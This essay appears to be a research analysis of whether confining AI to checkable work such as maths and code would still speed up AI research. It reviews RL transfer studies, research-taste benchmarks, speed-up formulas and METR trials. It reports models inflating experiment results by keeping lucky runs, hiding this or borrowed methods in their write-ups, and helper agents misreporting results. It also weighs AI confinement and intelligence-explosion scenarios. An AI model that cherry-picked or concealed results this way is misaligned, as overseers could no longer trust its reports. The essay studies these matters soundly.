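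The disagreement probably comes partly from the models the studies started with. Hu and colleagues' small model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, so it may already have had most of the general benefit of reasoning practice. Huan and colleagues started with a model that had no such practice and had much more room to improve.

A better controlled study suggests that the type of reward also matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward.

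| Test | Before (%) | Mathematics with a checker (%) | Conversation with a reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training helped with programming as much as training on conversation did. It also improved the model's conversation, but left it only about half as good as training with the reward model did. Using checkable questions from a broader range of subjects barely helped, as another model trained on 46 times as many questions reached 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Training with the reward model improved mathematics without using correct answers, possibly because human preferences already favour correct reasoning. Checkers are therefore not the only way to improve reasoning, and a developer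 who has not accepted confinement can use both checkers and reward models.

### Why the same training helps one model and hurts another

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 of Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming without improving everything else.

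Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Training on a question x changes how often the model uses each strategy z there, and part of that change carries over to another question x′:

P_after(z | x′) ∝ P_before(z | x′) · [P_after(z | x) / P_before(z | x)]ᶜ

Here c measures how alike the two questions are inside the model. Suppose a model has two strategies, calculating step by step and recalling a fact. Training on a mathematics problem raises calculation from 20% to 80% of its attempts, a factor of 4, and cuts recall from 80% to 20%, a factor of 0.25. On a legal question with c = 0.5, the factors become 2 and 0.5. If the model calculated on 30% of its attempts at the legal question before training and recalled on 70%, it now calculates on 63% and recalls on 37%. That helps if the question calls for step-by-step work and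 hurts if it depends on knowing a statute. Two models with different habits and different values of c can respond to the same training in opposite ways.

So far, training on checked tasks seems mostly to make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In one model's answers to 240 questions, the mean number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original never used it. Trained models often solved fewer mathematics problems than the originals when each had 1,024 tries, though they did better on a single try. One exception was a planning puzzle that the original Qwen rarely solved, where training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The added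 reliability is still valuable in an AI agent, which has to get many steps right in a row.

Transfer is uneven even between checkable domains. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%, and Xiaomi found that training on about 120,000 coding environments improved its model's mathematics and general reasoning. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training helped with puzzles and often hurt programming, and *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on other domains easily harms mathematics and science. Mixing the tasks is a practical remedy. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), one model trained on a uniform mixture did about as well in each domain as models trained on that domain alone.

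### What transfer means for confinement

All of these experiments started from models trained on a large share of the internet. None tested the kind of AI that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, one trained only on mathematics and computer science. If reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, an AI trained on nothing about law or medicine would have few strategies in those fields to strengthen. The evidence for transfer is a weak reason to expect such an AI to become general. That evidence is more relevant to the successor, whose developers would probably start from a general model and use the confined AI's exercises to improve it.

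In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued that reinforcement learning suits domains already covered in a model's training text, and that learning entirely new ones is a separate research problem. He also argued that AI improves in a domain when researchers work on it, and rarely by accident. If so, progress outside mathematics and code would depend on people building tasks for each new area.

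AI can now build many of those tasks. DeepSeek's pipeline imitates the interfaces of office and business software, and Xiaomi's generated 150,000 web-search problems with checkable answers. Developers can train a model directly on any work that a program can simulate and test, without relying on transfer. Checked tasks bring partial gains at best in work whose quality no program can test, such as giving advice or choosing a research question. But the gains are most reliable in mathematics and programming, so even with weak transfer, training on these tasks would produce a successor that is better at the checkable parts of AI research.

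## Research judgement that no checker can score

The third step of the objection to confinement is that an AI limited to checkable work can speed up AI research. That step fails if progress depends mainly on research judgement, meaning choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort when no automatic score exists. Researchers often call this taste. Several groups measured it in 2026, and most found AI models much weaker at it than at writing code.

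### Two unpublished papers

The most detailed test came from a team led from Princeton University. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the "shadow evaluation". They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's own authors to review what the agent produces. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

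Most earlier tests either scored agents on a fixed metric or sent AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the one that was accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the weights. The second, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. It becomes less accurate when new data differ from the examples it was given, and nobody may notice because the correct answers arrive late or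 never. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes in the data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPU time, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model. It could start helper agents and have another AI review its drafts. The instructions included no hints about promising approaches.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The only fault they couldn't fix was a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran them. The original papers' lead authors, David Africa and Viet Nguyen, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

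| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa called the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Nguyen objected to the logic of the other paper. Its agent had tried a few signals from inside the network, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The agent instead offered a simpler alarm, which scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

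### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and found five recurring failures: poor judgement of what a publishable result requires, uncreative responses to criticism, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and neglect of instructions.

Africa and Nguyen both thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind requested. Neither agent started over, although both could have launched a helper with no memory of the failed attempts.

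The agents also handled criticism badly. The AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that Africa and Nguyen later named, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection at NeurIPS.

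Kirgis and colleagues see those reviews as a possible way forward. If an AI can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as a training reward, which would let models practise judgement. The experiment cannot show whether such a reviewer exists, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The agents did not cheat, unlike many agents in propose-and-score loops. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence failed and wrote code that let others reproduce every result. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

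The team then repeated the TabPFN project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset to test on, but otherwise made most of the same mistakes, including running underpowered experiments and making no new contribution.

### How much two papers can establish

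Two projects are a very small sample, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed one towards its sweeping negative claim. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into their first conclusions.

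Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, and the team warns that this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs. As a partial safeguard, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. The collaborators were too pessimistic about engineering, where nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

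The study also lacks a comparison with a human researcher given the same six days and budget. The original work took its authors months. A good doctoral student might also have failed to produce a conference paper in six days, but probably would not have declared the problem impossible on the first day.

Some of the supporting evidence is already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models did not improve at a complicated board game over 30 attempts, even with notes on their earlier games. Ou has since found, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games.

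### Reinventing a known method

Epoch AI's own test produces a numerical score, which makes it closer to the work of a confined AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models tried to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours, no internet access and instructions to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

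On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training jobs and keeping the luckiest runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left its own out. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything carefully, which makes the models' help less valuable.

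The models had trouble carrying out a research idea as well as finding one, even with a score to guide them. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the project, and both showed signs of having learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the original paper.

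The test is harsher than it looks, though, because SDPO is one success from a field in which many human projects fail. Nobody knows how often a human team with 3,000 GPU hours would have matched it. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Choosing between proposals

A researcher with good judgement can tell a promising proposal from a weak one before anyone runs an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair one researcher was strongly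 confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' rates went as low as about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually produce between 40% and 60% agreement, so even Fable 5 barely beat chance.

Baig and colleagues found two causes. Reversing the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric prohibited this. When the team removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected.

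*TASTE* has a weak standard of truth because it measures agreement with particular researchers, not whether a proposal would have led to useful results. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had no web search and used little computation. The ten-minute figure is correct, with six minutes for reading alone and four for discussion.

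In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Instead of using panels of judges, the team compared the proposals with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This standard has its own bias, since a proposal that nobody pursued may still have been good.

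### Evidence that judgement is improving

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reached a much more favourable result by testing a narrower skill. It fixes the research problem and measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them. The model acts as the researcher, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the experiments. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of H100 GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

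Sherburn measures taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. On eight unpublished tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best of at least two human experts per task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This means it would need about 17 GPU hours for work that took the expert 40. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Since December 2025, the best models' advantage in computing has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The final score that models reach still doubles about every 14.6 months. The newest models therefore need far fewer experiments to get a good result, but their best results are improving much more slowly.

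According to the personal blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared next steps proposed by its models and its researchers during real work. It found that Opus 4.7's proposal was better than the researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%.

These results can be reconciled with the failures. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested. TasteVal also gives the model a fixed problem in which every experiment changes a score, whereas the TabPFN agent had to decide what would count as a solution and got that decision wrong. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar gap in social science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

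### Whether judgement will remain a barrier

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who devised the shadow evaluations with colleagues, expect the barrier to matter. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they accept that agents will bring rapid progress on measurable targets, such as making AI systems faster and cheaper. They doubt that such progress will lead to general self-improvement or explosive progress, because the steps AI does badly would hold back the rest. If AI learned those steps, other limits might take their place, such as scarce chips, slow real-world experiments or something nobody has noticed yet. They point out that few people saw the importance of good training environments until they proved useful.

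Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident in AI's engineering ability than in its research insight. Replying to a reader of the newsletter Import AI, Clark conceded that there is little evidence that AI can make contributions that shift a whole field, but noted that such contributions are relatively rare. Even if AI's research ability never improves, Clark expects better engineering to let firms move faster with fewer people.

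Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, asks readers to make a stronger assumption, that much of AI research can be reduced to software engineering. On that view, less of the work requires judgement than its reputation suggests. The blog post on Anthropic's measurements makes a different argument. Its writer had believed that AI could never learn taste, because the internet has little training data for it and no reliable signal to learn from, but changed position after seeing the scores rise.

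Knowing how much progress at the leading companies comes from optimizing metrics would settle much of this dispute, but Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. DeepSeek credits its recent gains almost entirely to better tasks and environments, which suggests that the share is large, though someone still had to decide that environments were worth building.

Training is the most direct way to improve judgement, but it needs a signal. Human opinions are a poor signal if experienced researchers agree on proposals only slightly more often than chance. Research outcomes are better, but they can take months. TasteVal shows that a developer can get outcomes quickly for problems with a score. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, describes a pattern in which laboratories optimize for a new evaluation once they see that it is within reach of their current methods. The parts of judgement that someone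 can turn into an evaluation will probably improve quickly, as the choice of experiments already has.

Running more small experiments can also replace some judgement. Sherburn's definition implies that a model with a quarter of an expert's taste needs four times the computing to reach the same score. A laboratory can provide that much for small training runs. But *An apple picking model for AI R&D* recounts that Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch agents mostly found small adjustments and seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas. More computing does not help when nobody can score the result. A laboratory also cannot test every idea in a full-size training run, so someone still has to choose which ones to try.

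The barrier therefore looks real for now but uneven. AI has largely overcome it in choosing experiments on a fixed problem, but not in choosing the problem, deciding what would count as an answer or recognizing a dead end that no score reveals. Without a score, the evidence isn't enough to predict reliably how long the barrier will last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

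### Judgement supplied by people

All these tests measure whether an AI can do research alone, which confinement does not require. Under confinement, the operators choose the question, pick the data, read the results and decide when to stop, and they ask the AI only for code, proofs and scores. In the shadow evaluations, the agents managed the work that a confined AI would do, and most of their failures were in work that people would still do themselves.

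The agent in the TabPFN project, which tested six approaches in 14 hours, would be a useful assistant to a researcher who knew not to accept its conclusion. That researcher could have looked at the first failed approach, seen that the test data were artificial and asked for a run on real data. Operators can also compensate for how agents handle money and time by setting budgets in software and restarting an agent that stops early. The AI's weak judgement therefore counts against a laboratory that runs itself, but it is much weaker evidence against step 3, which needs only a laboratory whose people work faster. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark reports that most people at the leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems, which speeds up everyone who works on AI research.

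Confinement removes one of the problems Epoch AI found. Fable 5 and Sol misled their readers mainly through their write-ups, and a scheme that admits only checkable outputs excludes write-ups. An operator could rerun the training script with new random starting weights. Lucky scores would tend to drop, though the rerun would take extra GPU time. The operator would still have to work out whether the method was new and whether it would work on a larger model.

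Confinement also would not keep out good judgement if the AI acquired it. A model in TasteVal contributes only its choice of experiments, and it could write each choice as a script for someone to run. The checker would not detect the choice, just as it would not detect an optimizer idea contained in update code. Confinement would exclude advice in plain English, such as a recommendation to abandon a project or a comparison of two proposals, but TASTE suggests that such advice is not yet very useful.

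Confinement would hurt a laboratory mainly by taking up its researchers' time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* cites Anthropic's estimate that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of its work. Most of those decisions are presumably small, such as which bug to look at next, and a confined AI could still make many of them inside its code. The rest would return to researchers, who would also have more results to read because the AI would produce experiments faster than before. A confined laboratory would therefore probably move more slowly than an unconfined rival, but still faster than one with no AI.

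## How much faster coding speeds up AI progress

A laboratory can still hand its coding and experiments to a confined AI if its people supply the judgement. How much sooner the laboratory reaches its next model depends on how much of the work gets faster, whether it has enough chips to keep pace, and whether each gain makes the next easier to find. Simple formulas describe each of these factors, but good data for them are scarce, and companies keep the best data secret.

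### The work that stays slow

In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl considered machines that could run only part of a program faster. Amdahl's law applies equally well to people. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a researcher spends 60% of the week on code and experiments (s = 0.6), an AI that makes this part ten times faster lets them do the same work in 40% + 6% = 46% of the time, a speed-up of 1/0.46, or about 2.2. An AI that did this part instantly would raise the speed-up only to 2.5, because the other 40% would take just as long as before.

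The share of hours a confined AI could cover depends on which checks its operators accept. It could probably cover between half and three quarters of the hours if they accept tests and metrics, but no more than a few per cent if they accept only proofs.

| Share of the work (s) | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (proofs only) | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4.0 |

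Amdahl's law assumes that people go on doing the same mix of work. In practice, a researcher who gets code almost free asks for more of it, and ten quick experiments can replace some of the careful thought that used to go into choosing one. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 two inputs can't replace each other at all, like left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, uses a formula that in the notation above becomes

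U = [s·k^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

where U is the factor by which the researcher's total output rises. Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes U = k^s, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. For s = 0.6 and k = 10, U is 2.2 at σ = 0, 2.9 at σ = 0.5 and 4.0 at σ = 1. Amdahl's law is therefore the cautious estimate.

### Computing power as a second input

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. The same kind of formula can combine research labour L with computing power K, each measured as a multiple of today's amount:

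R = [½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output. The weights of one half are a simplification that treats the two inputs as equally important. If K stays at 1 and only labour grows, R depends almost entirely on σ.

| Research labour | R at σ = 0.5 | R at σ = 1 | R at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

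At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to 1/(½/L + ½/K). Extra labour shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second stays at ½, so output can never more than double. At σ = 0.8 computing power still caps output, but at 16 times its starting level, which can be too high to matter for a while. At σ = 2 the labour term grows without limit, so output does too.

Labour can replace computing power when researchers choose experiments better or learn more from small ones, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the TasteVal test. But confirming that a method works on a very large model eventually requires training one.

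Economists' estimates of σ for AI research differ widely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found labour and computing power to be strong substitutes in their baseline model. Their second model, which accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, gave a σ of about zero. If a company's computing power doubles but a useful experiment also needs twice as much, its researchers can't run any more experiments than before. Both estimates rest on limited data about wages and research computing, and the whole range in the table above lies between them.

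Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument for a low value of σ. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research, but points out that inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other. This is reasonable evidence about small changes in inputs but poor evidence about thousandfold ones. The formula is also symmetrical, so at σ = 0.5 a fixed number of researchers could never more than double their output, however many chips they had. But computing power for AI experiments has grown by many orders of magnitude since the early 2010s, much faster than research staff, and a shortage of people has not stalled progress.

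A common compromise, which Kwa takes from the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, sets σ to 1 and makes research output proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling output without more chips requires 3.5 times the labour.

### From research to better models

AI progress has two main sources, algorithmic progress and training with more computing power, and faster research speeds up only the first. Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer because better data also contribute. Exercises that an AI writes to train its successor would count as better data.

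Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty, partly because they measure different things. The standard figure, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. The study covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI now puts the rate at about sixfold a year for frontier models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16 to 60 times a year by tracking the model that reached each level with the least computing power. Critics reply that this compares later models with a few, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

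In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. Yet he still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both statements can be true if companies need chips mainly to find better methods, and less for the final training run.

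The post *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80% of the total. With a middle value of 70%, the steps from coding to progress can be worked through for the researcher with s = 0.6:

1. Coding and experiments become 10 times faster.
2. By Amdahl's law, research labour becomes 2.2 times as productive.
3. With no extra chips, algorithmic progress becomes 2.2^0.55, or about 1.5 times as fast.
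4. Total AI progress becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.5, or about 1.4 times as fast.

A tenfold gain thus shrinks to a 1.4-fold gain. The post's estimate shrinks in the same way, from engineering that is 1.6 times faster to progress that is 1.15 or 1.2 times faster. If a confined AI did its share of the work instantly, the same steps would make progress 1.3 times faster for a share of one half and 1.8 times faster for three quarters. These figures are low because the second step uses Amdahl's law. Using the Cobb-Douglas form instead would raise the 1.4 to 1.8.

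### When one gain speeds up the next

The calculation so far assumes that the AI stays the same. But more efficient software also lets a company run more copies of its AI on the same chips, and those copies can do research. This process could keep accelerating without any new chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion.

Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and computing power is fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling also takes more effort because the easy ideas have gone. The total effort needed rises by a factor of 2^(1/r) from one doubling to the next, so the time needed changes by

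time ratio = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so a first doubling that takes 6 months is followed by doublings that take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 6 months. If r is 0.5, the later doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. Progress with fixed computing power therefore accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

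Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that r is between about 0.4 and 3.6. The second doubling would take 17 months at the low end and less than four months at the high end. Epoch AI has also found that r could be above 1, though the evidence varies by context. The published estimates therefore do not settle whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

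Past measurements may also overstate r. Some methods help large models far more than small ones, so part of the apparent return on research may come from simultaneous growth in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but expects the distortion to be small. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, in which case computing power would hardly change between measurements. Outsiders can't check this, so Davidson wants the companies to publish the data.

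The condition on r also assumes that AI can do every part of the research, which would not hold if AI were confined to verifiable software tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Each chip does more AI research, and the share of tasks only humans can do gets smaller. When tasks can't replace one another, the first effect soon reaches a limit. With 40% of the work left to people, even unlimited AI labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast. Cutting the human share to 20% raises the limit to 5 times. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which would lower both figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including chips for running the AI researchers, chips for training and a shortage of data.

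A confined AI cannot take over the human share of the work, whatever r is, so its contribution is closer to a single jump than to a feedback loop. Suppose a laboratory's research input, labour and chips combined, already doubles every year. If a confined AI multiplies that input by 1.5 once, the laboratory ends up about seven months ahead of where it would have been and then moves at its old pace. But if developers don't confine the AI's successor, the successor can take on some of the work that people kept for themselves, and the ceiling on the speedup rises.

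### Why lines of code mislead

Companies mostly publish figures about code. In June 2026, Anthropic's models were writing 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An October securities filing put the September share above 90%, as Infobae reported that month in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing.

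An engineer who takes as long to describe and review a program as it once took to write saves no time, even if an AI writes all the code. Output per person is therefore a more informative measure of speed-up than the share of code written by AI. Kwa starts from an earlier Anthropic figure, which put code per contributor in the second quarter of 2026 at 8 times the 2021–2024 level. Assuming that researchers once spent half their time coding, Kwa gets an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, for the researcher as a whole.

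The uplift hardly depends on σ. If code and other work are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), researchers should respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on other work. For code output to rise eightfold despite that shift, coding must have become 23 times faster per hour, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If the two are good substitutes (σ = 2), researchers should spend more of their time coding, so a 4.8-fold gain per hour is enough, and the uplift is 2.91. They cannot be strict complements, because other work took half the week, and code output could then have at most doubled.

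The estimates agree at an 8-fold increase in code only by coincidence. At a 45-fold increase, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 at σ = 0.5, 6.7 at σ = 1 and 12 at σ = 2. The 3.7 figure would require coding to be 550 times faster, which is hard to believe. The more the amount of code grows, the less useful it is for estimating how much faster research is going.

In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 in a version that discounts the eightfold figure for this and assumes AI speeds up routine code more than critical code. People also write things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies in a project and redoing all its statistics for one sanity check. A commenter on Kwa's note described the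 same thing in product development, where the team tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often.

Kwa estimates an uplift of around 2.5 from coding agents alone, which means about 1.7 times faster research if computing power stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tried to measure code by the effort it represents, and found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

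### Trials and surveys

A randomized trial is the cleanest way to measure a speed-up. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, and tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. These are speed-ups of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

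METR gives the results little weight because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were increasingly missing from the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The true effect was probably larger than measured, but the trial can't show by how much. No later trial of this kind covers the much stronger agents of late 2026.

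In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work, which people tend to confuse. The median respondent said AI made their tasks 3 times faster. METR asked about value in several ways, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected a gap, since people use AI for work that wouldn't have been worth the time without it. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

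METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used public records rather than opinions to track progress on seven optimization problems, including the nanoGPT speedrun, a commercial solver for planning problems and the chess program Stockfish. None showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and only one change to it has been credited to a language model, for making the program 0.6% faster. By contrast, the number of reported software vulnerabilities had risen sharply.

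This result counts against the expectation that a confined AI will transform research, because these are the kind of problems a checker can score. METR finds it puzzling, given how easily TTT-Discover and similar systems break individual records. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more money searching for vulnerabilities. Companies may also keep their best optimizations secret, and at least one limits what its public models will do for frontier AI development. The public record is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the leading companies.

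### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only detailed outside study of such a company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, drawing on about fifteen interviews and internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

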